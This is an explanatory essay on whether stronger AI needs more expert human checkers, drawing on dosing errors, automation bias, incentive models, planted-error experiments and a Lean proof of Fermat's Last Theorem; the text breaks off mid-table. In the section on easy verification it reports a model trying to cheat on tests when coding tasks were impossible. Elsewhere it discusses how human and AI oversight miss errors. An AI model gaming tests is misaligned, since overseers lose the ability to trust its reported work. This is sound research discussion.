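# Does safe use of stronger AI require more expert users rather than fewer?

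## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Doctors, lawyers and programmers do this because AI systems still make mistakes. One AI system is stronger than another if it is right more often or on harder tasks. Stronger systems make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice. Some people conclude that safe use will require more expert users, and others conclude that it will require fewer.

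### One answer and three readers

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for hospitals to review AI failures and illustrates it with test cases. In one, a 54-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis has just joined a new clinic. Her old records list 10 mg of methotrexate but give no schedule, and she asks her doctor to renew it at 10 mg a day, the dose on her pill bottle's label. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recommended renewing the daily dose, with routine monitoring and blood tests in six weeks.

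Arthritis patients should take methotrexate once a week. Taking it every day can kill them. The woman is fictional, but in *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020), Britain's medicines regulator counted 11 British reports since 2006 of serious toxicity after accidental daily dosing.

Suppose a pharmacist, a junior doctor and the patient each read the model's answer. The pharmacist would probably question the word "daily". In a survey of Swiss pharmacists, 35% of those in community pharmacies and 48% of those in hospitals had personally come across this error (Brühwiler, Gresch and Schwappach, 2023, *Implementation status of safety measures to prevent errors with non-oncologic methotrexate*). Even so, pharmacists sometimes fail to stop the error. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *GPhC writes to pharmacy teams after methotrexate dispensed* describes a British pharmacy that supplied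 the drug with an instruction to take it once daily.

The junior doctor's case is harder to judge. He knows the drug and may half remember that some cancer patients take it every day, which is true but dangerous to rely on here. The patient has the least reason to hesitate, since the answer agrees with her pill bottle. A single search would bring up the regulator's warning, but she has no reason to run one. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, similarly argues that students need little competence to check an answer when a quick check exists, but that those who hand their work to AI wholesale may never learn to tell when they need to check.

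### Three claims inside one

"Stronger AI needs more expert users" bundles together three claims, and any of them can be true while the others are false.

One is that each output takes more work to check. This work is usually called the verification burden, meaning the time, effort and skill needed to establish whether an output is good enough to use. The cognitive engineer Karen Feigh explains in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) why it can be heavy. A writer generally knows when a draft is finished, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, as airport screeners do with unusual threats. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies this to accurate AI and concludes that verifying its output can take more effort as its errors become rarer.

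Another claim is that the errors that remain take more expertise to notice. This is plausible if AI masters the easy cases first. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) tested four chatbots from 2024 on the medication of elderly patients, and for three of them the quality of the answers fell as the patients' kidney function got worse. But strong systems also make elementary mistakes, such as the methotrexate answer. The skill a check requires is also separate from the time it takes. Spotting the methotrexate mistake takes knowledge but almost no time, while a careful layperson can do the long job of comparing two hundred quotations with their sources.

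The last claim, about headcount, is that a larger share of users, or more people in total, must be experts. Share and total can move in opposite directions. For example, a clinic might ask an AI system 100 drug questions a week and need an expert to look at 20 of the answers. With a stronger system, it might need an expert for only 5 in every 100. But if the better answers lead staff to ask 1,000 questions a week, experts will have 50 answers to look at, two and a half times as many as before, even though the share needing an expert has fallen by three quarters.

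### Where the worry comes from

The worry is older than modern AI. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined industrial plants and aircraft cockpits where a computer did the routine work and a human operator stood by for emergencies. Designers automated because they thought operators were unreliable, but left operators the tasks that they could not automate. The skills for these tasks fade without use. An operator who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner and send the process into oscillation. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step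 in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She also calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task", because if a plant installs a computer to make better decisions than the operator, the operator has no clear grounds for rejecting one.

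Later researchers described a related habit called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, argues that reliability worsens this bias, because people who keep finding no errors stop checking. In Stein's view experts are partly protected, because a physician can usually recognise an implausible recommendation, while a lay user has no independent standard to judge it by. This protection may be weaker than Stein suggests, since experts can use their knowledge to catch an error only if they check the output. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites earlier research in which experts also showed the bias, and in which neither training nor instructions prevented it.

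Gan and Gan also turn Bainbridge's argument about fading skill into a mathematical model. In their numerical illustration, a better automated checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while it works. But the organisation then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker first fails, its staff catch only 21.5 percent of errors, compared with 75 percent in an organisation with the weaker checker. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and were not measured in a real workplace.

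Bainbridge's argument is about how skilled the person standing by must be, not how many such people are needed, so it lends the headcount claim little direct support. Part of the argument also depends on time pressure. Bainbridge grants that people who are not rushed can be impressive problem solvers, and a doctor renewing a prescription has minutes where a control-room operator may have seconds. The point about skill applies better to AI. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Tate and Yang (2026), in *Like drinking from a firehose*, raise the same concern about people who review AI output. They warn that when experts resign, more junior colleagues who trust AI more may replace them, and that it is unclear where the next experts would come from.

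### The case for fewer experts

The opposing view is that stronger AI needs fewer expert users because it makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak system gets one dose in a hundred wrong and an expert catches nine out of ten of those errors. One wrong dose in a thousand still reaches a patient. A system that errs once in ten thousand doses would let through a tenth as many wrong doses with nobody checking it. Experts can also replace right answers with wrong ones, and they have more opportunities to do so when the AI is right more often.

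Software can also do some of the checking, and repetition does not make it less reliable. A rule that flags daily methotrexate for arthritis would have caught the answer in the test case. Mui and colleagues recommend such a rule, along with pharmacist review of high-risk refills, but few pharmacies seem to have one. Brühwiler and colleagues found that 96% of the Swiss community pharmacies that answered the question, and 71% of the hospital pharmacies, had no alert for a daily dose.

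AI can also check AI. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions* (2026), models acting as judges were good at detecting wrong doses and units but less good at detecting missing steps. Similarly, in *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, models did satisfactorily on rule-based errors, such as the wrong route of administration, but poorly on complex prescriptions for children and cancer patients. If models become as good at the harder checks, much of the case for human checkers disappears. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model cannot detect the errors it makes consistently, and that in high-stakes fields somebody who understands the content has to accept responsibility for it. The first point is a real problem when a model checks itself, but less so when the checker is a fixed rule or a different model that makes different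 errors. The second point is about who is responsible for a mistake, which is a separate question from who would have caught it.

A correct answer is most useful to the people least able to work it out themselves. A pharmacist already knows that methotrexate is a weekly drug, but telling a patient with a mislabelled bottle could prevent an overdose. If only pharmacists could use such a system, patients would avoid its rare wrong answers but lose the benefit of all its correct ones.

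### What to count

Much of this dispute is about quantities that need separate names. If an AI gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, its error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 5%. A reviewer who corrects 30 of those 50 has a catch rate of 60%. If the reviewer also changes 10 correct answers into wrong ones, each of those changes is a harmful override. The final 1,000 answers then contain 20 missed errors and 10 new ones, which makes the residual error 3%. Residual error includes mistakes by both the AI and the person, and it is the figure that matters to a patient. A stronger system lowers the error rate almost by definition, but its effect on the catch rate and on harmful overrides has to be measured, and may differ depending on whether the user is a pharmacist or a patient.

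It also matters whether the expert is the user, meaning the person who puts the question to the AI and first reads the answer, or someone who checks the work later. *Improving feedback on junior doctors' prescribing errors* describes two British teaching hospitals where first-year doctors did much of the prescribing and pharmacists visited the wards for one to three hours each weekday to check it. If those doctors began to consult an AI system, the users would be novices, but experts would still check their prescriptions. In a lawsuit, the opposing lawyer or the judge can catch the user's errors.

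Regulators sometimes require expertise at the start instead. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *New measures to avoid potentially fatal dosing errors with methotrexate* advises that only physicians with expertise in the drug should prescribe it. A similar rule for AI would be an expertise gate, which makes access to a system, or authority to act on its output, depend on the user's qualifications or tested skill. The same EMA review found that the dosing error can occur at any step from prescribing the drug to the patient taking it at home, which is a reason to doubt that a gate at one step is enough.

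"Expert" can refer to domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject (here pharmacology), or to skill with AI, which means knowing where such systems tend to fail, how to ask, and when to look things up. A patient can be skilled with AI without knowing pharmacology. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time, for example by comparing the output with other online sources. That habit would have exposed the methotrexate error. But people may not check regularly. Lockey and Gillespie (2025), in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*, found that 66% of employees who use AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it.

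### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show what follows if, for example, people pay less attention as errors become rarer, but not whether their attention does drop or by how much.

Experiments with planted errors help measure how well people catch AI mistakes, because researchers put the mistakes into the output themselves and know exactly what there was to catch. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), for example, instructs a model to add one wrong dose or timing to a sound health answer, where the error could plausibly harm a reader who followed it. Researchers must also count how often people reject correct output, because otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, and they often seemed to recognise a bad output without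 changing their own rating. However, researchers choose the errors and can plant far more of them than a strong system would make. If people miss rare errors more often, these experiments overstate how many errors people would catch in practice.

Usage records, such as logs of which AI suggestions programmers accepted, cover ordinary work on a large scale. They omit mistakes that nobody found, and a raw comparison of experts and novices can mislead because the two groups may bring different tasks to the tool. Court records are even more selective, since they include an invented citation only after somebody has caught it. They are therefore better evidence of who catches these errors than of how often the errors are missed. Mui and colleagues expect the same problem in hospitals, where staff are more likely to review an AI error if they recognise that AI was involved.

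Clinical trials can measure outcomes directly, such as cancers found or patients harmed, and random assignment rules out most other explanations for a difference. But a trial tests one tool with one group of users, and a stronger system has often replaced that tool by the time the results appear.

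## What theory predicts about errors and checking

Three numbers determine how many wrong results are left after checking. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the checker's catch rate, and o the rate of harmful overrides, as a share of the AI's correct outputs. A final result can be wrong because the AI made a mistake and the checker missed it, which happens in e(1 − c) of all cases. It can also be wrong because the AI was right and the checker spoiled the answer, which happens in (1 − e)o of them. Together:

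residual error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o

This formula only counts the ways to end up with a wrong result, so no observation could refute it. The disagreement is about what happens to c and o as e falls.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weaker AI gets 20% of its answers wrong, and that novices catch 30% of these errors and experts 60%. A stronger AI gets only 4% wrong, but its errors are harder to notice, so novices catch 10% of them and experts 40%. Suppose also, for now, that nobody turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so o is zero.

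| AI | Checker | Error rate | Catch rate | Residual error | Outputs read per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Novice | 20% | 30% | 14% | 17 |
| Weaker | Expert | 20% | 60% | 8% | 8 |
| Stronger | Novice | 4% | 10% | 3.6% | 250 |
| Stronger | Expert | 4% | 40% | 2.4% | 63 |

Novices and experts both catch a smaller share of the stronger AI's errors, but they end up with fewer wrong results than with the weaker AI. A novice with the stronger AI also gets fewer wrong results than an expert with the weaker one. Replacing a novice with an expert prevents 60 wrong results per 1,000 outputs with the weaker AI, but only 12 with the stronger one.

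This last result hardly depends on the catch rates. At an error rate of 4%, replacing a novice who caught no errors with an expert who caught them all would prevent 40 errors per 1,000 outputs, still fewer than 60. So once an AI is accurate enough, an expert necessarily adds less per output than before, no matter how hard the remaining errors are to spot.

Better AI can make the final results worse, but only if the improvement is modest. If the AI's error rate fell from 20% to 15% and the share of errors that experts catch fell from 60% to 40%, the error rate after checking would rise from 8% to 9%. With an AI that has a 4% error rate, the rate after checking could not exceed 4%, provided experts don't change correct answers to wrong ones.

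Experts also catch fewer errors per hour when they check the stronger AI. They read about 8 of the weaker AI's outputs for each error they catch, and about 63 of the stronger AI's. At five minutes per output, catching one error takes around 40 minutes with the weaker AI and more than five hours with the stronger one.

Growth in use can reverse part of this. Suppose people ask the weaker AI 1,000 questions and the stronger AI 10,000. The number of wrong final results rises from 140 to 360 if novices check the answers, and from 80 to 240 if experts do. Replacing novices with experts now prevents 120 errors instead of 60, but the experts have ten times as much to read. The total number of errors is a poor measure of harm, though, because the additional 9,000 answers replace either a person's unaided answer, which could also be wrong, or no answer at all.

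The example also assumes that people give both systems the same tasks. If they give the stronger AI harder work, its error rate may not fall, and they will probably catch a smaller share of its errors.

### When checking does more harm than good

Experts sometimes change right answers to wrong ones. Checking reduces error only if the checker removes more errors than they add, so that ec is greater than (1 − e)o. Rearranging gives a break-even error rate:

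checking helps only if e > o/(c + o)

An expert who catches 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct answers reduces the share of wrong results only if the AI's error rate is above about 7%. The stronger AI's error rate is 4%, so this expert would raise the share of wrong results to about 5.3%.

The weaker AI gives 4 correct answers for every wrong one, and the stronger AI gives 24. To be useful with the stronger AI, a checker must therefore be more than 24 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With the weaker AI, the checker need only be more than 4 times as likely. An expert who corrects 40% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones is useful with either AI. A novice who corrects 10% and spoils 1% is useful only with the weaker one.

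So stronger AI raises the skill a person needs before their checking helps, but this does not mean that more users must be experts. The novice in this example will be wrong less often by accepting the stronger AI's answer than by second-guessing it.

The break-even error rate changes if some errors are worse than others. If each error the checker catches would have done k times as much harm as each error the checker introduces, the break-even rate is o/(kc + o). For a pharmacist who stops fatal doses and occasionally delays a sound prescription, k might be 10, which lowers the break-even point for the expert above from 7% to 0.7%. This expert should then check the stronger AI after all. If the errors introduced do more harm than those caught, and k is 0.1, the break-even point is 43% and even the weaker AI is better left unchecked. The value of k depends on the harm from the errors the checker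 catches, not from all the errors the AI makes, so a reviewer who fixes every misspelling but misses a tenfold overdose has a high catch rate and a very small k.

### Checking costs that do not fall with computing power

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the capacity to check will limit how much useful work AI can do. In their economic model, the cost of having AI do a task halves whenever the available computing power doubles. The cost of checking the result follows a different rule:

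cost of checking = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether the work was good. It is milliseconds for a program that does not compile and years for a venture capital investment. The model counts the whole delay as a cost because the person who approved the work is responsible for it during that time. Faster computers do not reduce any term in this formula.

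Experience makes a checker faster but more expensive. Suppose an expert with four times a colleague's experience needs a quarter of the time for each check but earns eight times as much per hour. Each check by the expert then costs twice as much.

A firm will pay for a check only if it costs less than the firm's checking budget, which depends on what a failure would cost the firm itself. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to hire expert checkers where liability or regulation makes failure expensive, such as in health care and finance, and to use unchecked AI elsewhere. As the volume of AI work grew, even the firms with experts would have to check samples rather than everything. Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to become scarcer, because juniors build it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. In this model, the amount of expert checking may shrink even as the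 need for it grows.

In the model, AI accuracy counts for little. The resources needed for checking do not depend on the error rate, and AI work that people lack the resources to check adds nothing to useful output. In the worked example, 96% of the stronger AI's answers are correct before anyone checks them, and many would be useful to someone who could not check them. The model is more convincing where a single failure could wipe out the value of many successes.

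Its main prediction would be wrong if, in fields with long feedback delays, the expert time spent per usable output fell as fast as the cost of producing that output. Finding over the years that unchecked AI work was as good as checked work would also count against the prediction.

### Paying people to find rare errors

A checker who could find an error may not bother to look for it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The rarer an AI's errors are, the more an employer has to pay people to keep looking for them. A rational firm might therefore delay adopting better AI, use it without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps its staff alert.

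Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model, the employer can see whether the final result is right but not how hard the checker worked. If the AI has a 4% error rate, a checker who approves every answer without reading it is right 96% of the time, so effort makes a difference only in the other 4% of cases.

Their simplest example shows how fast the required reward rises as the AI makes fewer errors. Effort runs from 0 to 1, the catch rate equals effort, and effort costs the checker half its square. A checker who earns a reward R for each correct result will then choose a catch rate of R × e, where e is the AI's error rate. To get a catch rate of 40%, the employer has to offer 2 units per correct result with the weaker AI, 10 with the stronger one, and 400 with an AI that errs once in a thousand outputs. If the employer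 keeps paying 2 units with the stronger AI, the catch rate falls from 40% to 8%.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the payment needed to keep people trying grows without limit as errors become rarer. This holds even for rules that use random spot checks or bonuses for a good overall record, although a better-designed rule might slow the growth.

The proof assumes that checkers care only about money and effort, that they know the AI's error rate, and that their pay for a task is never negative. The last assumption matters a great deal for professionals. In the simple illustration, a fine of 10 units for each wrong result creates the same incentive as a reward of 10 for each right one. Since only 2.4% of results would be wrong, the checker would pay an average of 0.24 units per output. Doctors and lawyers face something like this fine in malpractice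 claims and court sanctions. But those penalties apply only to errors that somebody later discovers, and as errors become rarer, the fine needed to keep checking worthwhile grows until nobody could pay it.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. If an employer puts a wrong answer into 5% of outputs and pays 8 units for each one the checker corrects, the simple version again gives a catch rate of 40%. This time the result does not depend on how accurate the AI is, and the bonus costs the employer only 0.16 units per output. The method works because checkers cannot tell which outputs contain planted errors without checking them all. The planted errors have to look like real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing AI mistakes that people have already corrected. A hospital would also have to make sure that a planted overdose never reached a patient if the checker missed it.

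Some evidence suggests that incentives matter in practice. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people without an incentive to check AI advice tend to accept it, even when their own judgement would have been better. It also found that bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgement should help most improved the results, but people put in more mental effort and completed fewer tasks. A direct test of the incentive model would keep pay fixed and vary how often errors occur. If people caught the same share of rare errors as of common ones, the model would be wrong about what motivates people to check.

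Employers could also ask people to check less. The incentive model treats every output as equally likely to be wrong, but an AI system may be able to flag the outputs it is unsure about. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy in the study left the confident cases to the AI and gave the uncertain ones to people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. The demand for checkers may therefore depend as much on how well a system's confidence predicts its errors as on its accuracy. This approach would miss errors made with high confidence, because nobody would check those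 outputs.

Rare errors may also let experts' skills fade, as Bainbridge warned. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) models this mathematically, assuming that people gain skill when they review work in which the AI has failed and lose skill whenever work bypasses them. If they lose one-twentieth as much skill from each job that bypasses them as they gain from reviewing one failure, then to keep their skill steady they must review 20% of jobs when the AI fails on 20%, and 56% when it fails on 4%.

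Of these models, this one most directly supports the claim that better AI requires more human checking. But the result depends on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's current failures. If experts could maintain their skills by practising on old cases or planted errors, the review share would not have to rise.

### Errors that checkers share

A second AI is a good substitute for a human checker only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that AI systems increasingly make the same mistakes. Some of a model's errors are random, while others come from training data and methods that many models share. According to Bauer, progress removes the random errors first, so a larger proportion of the remaining errors are shared.

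Bauer relies here on a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of this agreement would be due to chance if the questions had few possible wrong answers. More tellingly, the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Bauer also cites Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that AI judges tended to give higher scores to models that resembled them.

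In another invented example, suppose a second model checks the AI's outputs. It shares 5 of the weaker AI's 20 errors per 100 outputs, and 3 of the stronger AI's 4. It catches all the errors it does not share and no others, so its catch rate drops from 75% with the weaker AI to 25% with the stronger one. Uncaught errors still fall from 5 to 3 per 100 outputs, because the stronger AI makes so few errors.

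The greater danger is false confidence, which Catalini and colleagues also warn about. If two models each erred independently on 4% of outputs, both would be wrong on only 0.16%. A firm that assumed independence would expect to miss errors at roughly that rate, but the true rate in this example is about nineteen times as high.

Bauer does not estimate how large the shared part is, and excludes checks with a definite answer, such as whether a program compiles. The argument would fail if a checking model from another developer caught as large a share of errors from a strong model as from a weak one.

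Shared errors are a reason to use human checkers only if people have different blind spots from the AI. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute give reasons to doubt that they do. The paper is about using AI to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended. Developers train models partly on human approval, which removes errors if people reliably recognise good answers. If their judgement is systematically flawed, the training removes only the errors they notice, and the remaining errors are the kind that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

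Human review after the fact has a similar effect. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which 50 are obvious and 50 subtle, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The reviewer finds 50 errors, and 45 of the remaining 50 are subtle. A second reviewer with the same abilities would catch only 9 of those 50, or 18%. Adding more reviewers of the same kind soon achieves little, while a reviewer with different knowledge might do much better.

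Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes that no human researcher would make. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model being tested that the test is for deception. A reviewer may not think to look for that. In later stages, the AI's arguments might rest on concepts that no human reviewer could follow. Experts would then be little safer than novices, which weakens the case for relying on expert review as well as the case for doing without it.

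The paper acknowledges that many current AI errors are relatively easy to catch, and that in most fields later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Its main concern is alignment research, where a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error. Medicine is somewhere in between, because doctors soon learn of some bad outcomes but may never trace a slow harm to the advice that caused it.

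One could test the argument by giving the same reviewers AI-written and human-written research with known errors. If they caught the AI's errors as often as the human ones, and continued to do so with newer models, the argument would be much weaker.

### When checking is easier than producing

The models so far assume that somebody has to study each output and judge it, but there is often a quicker way to check. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 can take two dozen trial divisions, but confirming that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification. Their examples are protein structures and mathematical proofs, where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. In such cases, checking a stronger AI's answers does not require more expertise.

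Many everyday checks are of this kind. An office assistant can look up whether a court case exists, and a programmer can run a set of tests after every change. But each check covers only part of what matters. A real case may not support the lawyer's argument, and a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody tested. AI systems also sometimes try to pass the tests without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible. Someone still has to choose good tests, and that may take more expertise than running them.

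Researchers could measure how far this reply holds by comparing how long experts take to check a piece of work with how long they take to produce it. Where the two times are about equal, there is no easy check, and the arguments about cost and attention apply in full. AI that helps people check could change the ratio.

### The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics has gone furthest in replacing expert judgement with software. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude used it to write a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of Claude agents produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days, including about 29,500 intermediate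 theorems.

A proof can be too long for any referee to read. Even Andrew Wiles's original proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 129 pages, took experts months to check. After he first presented it in 1993, they took two months to find a critical gap, which took a year to repair.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people contributed no mathematics to the proof except the one-line statement of the theorem. The AI agents made many mistakes. One approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only reasoned about. Such mistakes could waste time but could not make the final result wrong, because Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows.

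Afterwards the team recompiled all the theorems and confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. It then checked the proof with two outside tools. One replayed it through Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, and the other was an independent version of that kernel.

Software cannot confirm that a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated, unrelated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". A correct proof of that statement would not prove the Riemann hypothesis. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a trusted statement that its maintainers had checked, and Anthropic's team derived that statement from its own version. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the Lean community requires a Lean expert to confirm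 that the formal statement matches the claim. In an earlier AI project, people checked the critical statements by hand, according to a team member in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), a record of discussions among Lean users.

The expert does not have to check the thousands of intermediate theorems in the same way. An odd definition in the middle of the proof might have kept the agents from reaching the goal, but it could not have changed the goal. The expert's work therefore depends on the length of the statement and the definitions it uses, not on the length of the proof. Once an expert has approved a statement, anyone can rely on it, including people who could not have judged it themselves.

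The software can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The bug was outside the kernel, the trick was visible in the list of axioms, and Lean's developers fixed the bug within days. But a user who looked only at the check marks in the editor would have been fooled. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. It lists risks that remain even after the strictest check, including a bug that affects all the checkers and human error in the theorem statement. If independent checkers all accepted a proof that later turned out to be invalid, the case for using software instead of experts to check proofs would be much weaker.

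Few other fields have goals that anyone can state so exactly. Pharmacy software can flag a prescription for daily methotrexate, but nobody can write an equally exact rule for the best treatment for a particular patient with arthritis, so a doctor still has to judge the answer itself.

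## Experiments in which the AI was made to be wrong

When an answer can't be checked mechanically, safety depends on how often a person notices that it is wrong. The worked examples above used invented catch rates. Researchers measure real catch rates by planting errors in an AI's advice or by picking questions that the AI gets wrong on its own.

Most of these experiments report how often people gave the right final answer after the AI had given them a wrong one, rather than reporting a catch rate directly. This figure is close to a catch rate but tends to be higher, because a person who never read the advice can answer correctly without noticing the error.

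### Lay people

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five online experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

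One of the experiments also measured confidence. Participants without AI answered 28% of the questions correctly, declined to answer 17% and got the other 55% wrong. Those with AI answered 10% correctly, declined to answer 1% and got 89% wrong. Yet their average confidence was 76 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 30 for those without AI.

The AI also misled people who would otherwise have answered correctly. If it had persuaded only those who would have declined or answered wrongly, the share of correct answers would have stayed at 28%, but it fell by almost two thirds. Some of the lost correct answers would have been lucky guesses, but others would probably have come from people who knew the answer or could have worked it out.

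Marcoccia and colleagues also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants consulted the AI a little less often than those in the same experiment without the incentive, and their accuracy with AI was 17% rather than 10%. This fits the incentive models above, in which people check more carefully when they have something to lose from mistakes. But people with the same incentive and no AI still did much better, getting 33% right. Results were similar in the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

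Because the AI was wrong nearly every time, these experiments cannot show how people treat an AI that is usually right. They also had no comparison group of film experts. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, on the questions, the models all got the hardest one wrong but often answered the others correctly. So a better model would have prevented many of these errors even if people were no better at checking its answers.

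### Students and junior clinicians

A little medical knowledge does not seem to protect users much against misleading AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Students who read misleading explanations were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

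If correct explanations had no benefit, a more accurate AI would do these students less harm but would never help them. That is hard to believe as a general rule, and a trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, say that a student experiment with the same result resembled artificial test-taking more than real diagnostic work. They also suggest that the result may have occurred because learners gain only shallow knowledge from fluent, ready-made answers.

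*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes an experiment with junior clinicians that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. The clinicians looked for hallucinations, false statements made up by the AI, in medical information from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when a mistake would have been more dangerous for the patient.

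This catch rate is very low, but all the participants were junior, so the experiment cannot show how much inexperience contributed to it. A false statement surrounded by true ones may also be harder to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

### Physicians with training in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 qualified doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice and ordinary medical references. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases.

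The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The flawed-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, and the doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with bad advice. The researchers' adjusted estimate of the gap, which is larger, would imply about 54%. Both figures are far above the junior clinicians' 15.8%, but some of these doctors may not have read the bad advice, since only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

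The trial had no group that worked without AI. The doctors in the comparison group had correct AI advice, so part of the gap between the groups comes from that help rather than from the other doctors being misled. Every doctor also took the AI training, so untrained doctors might have done worse, although Ashoo concludes from the trial that the training made no difference. The trial does show that 20 hours of training is not enough to make doctors immune to wrong AI advice.

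### Lay people, students and physicians compared

The largest of the medical studies, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students on photographs of skin conditions. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.

The lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each one showed a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image-recognition model gave them the right answer for 10 of the photographs and the wrong answer for 2. The wrong answers were the model's own errors, and the researchers chose the photographs so that everyone would see the same number of them. Some participants saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most, a set of similar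 images, or an explanation written by a language model.

With AI, the lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of explanation.

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
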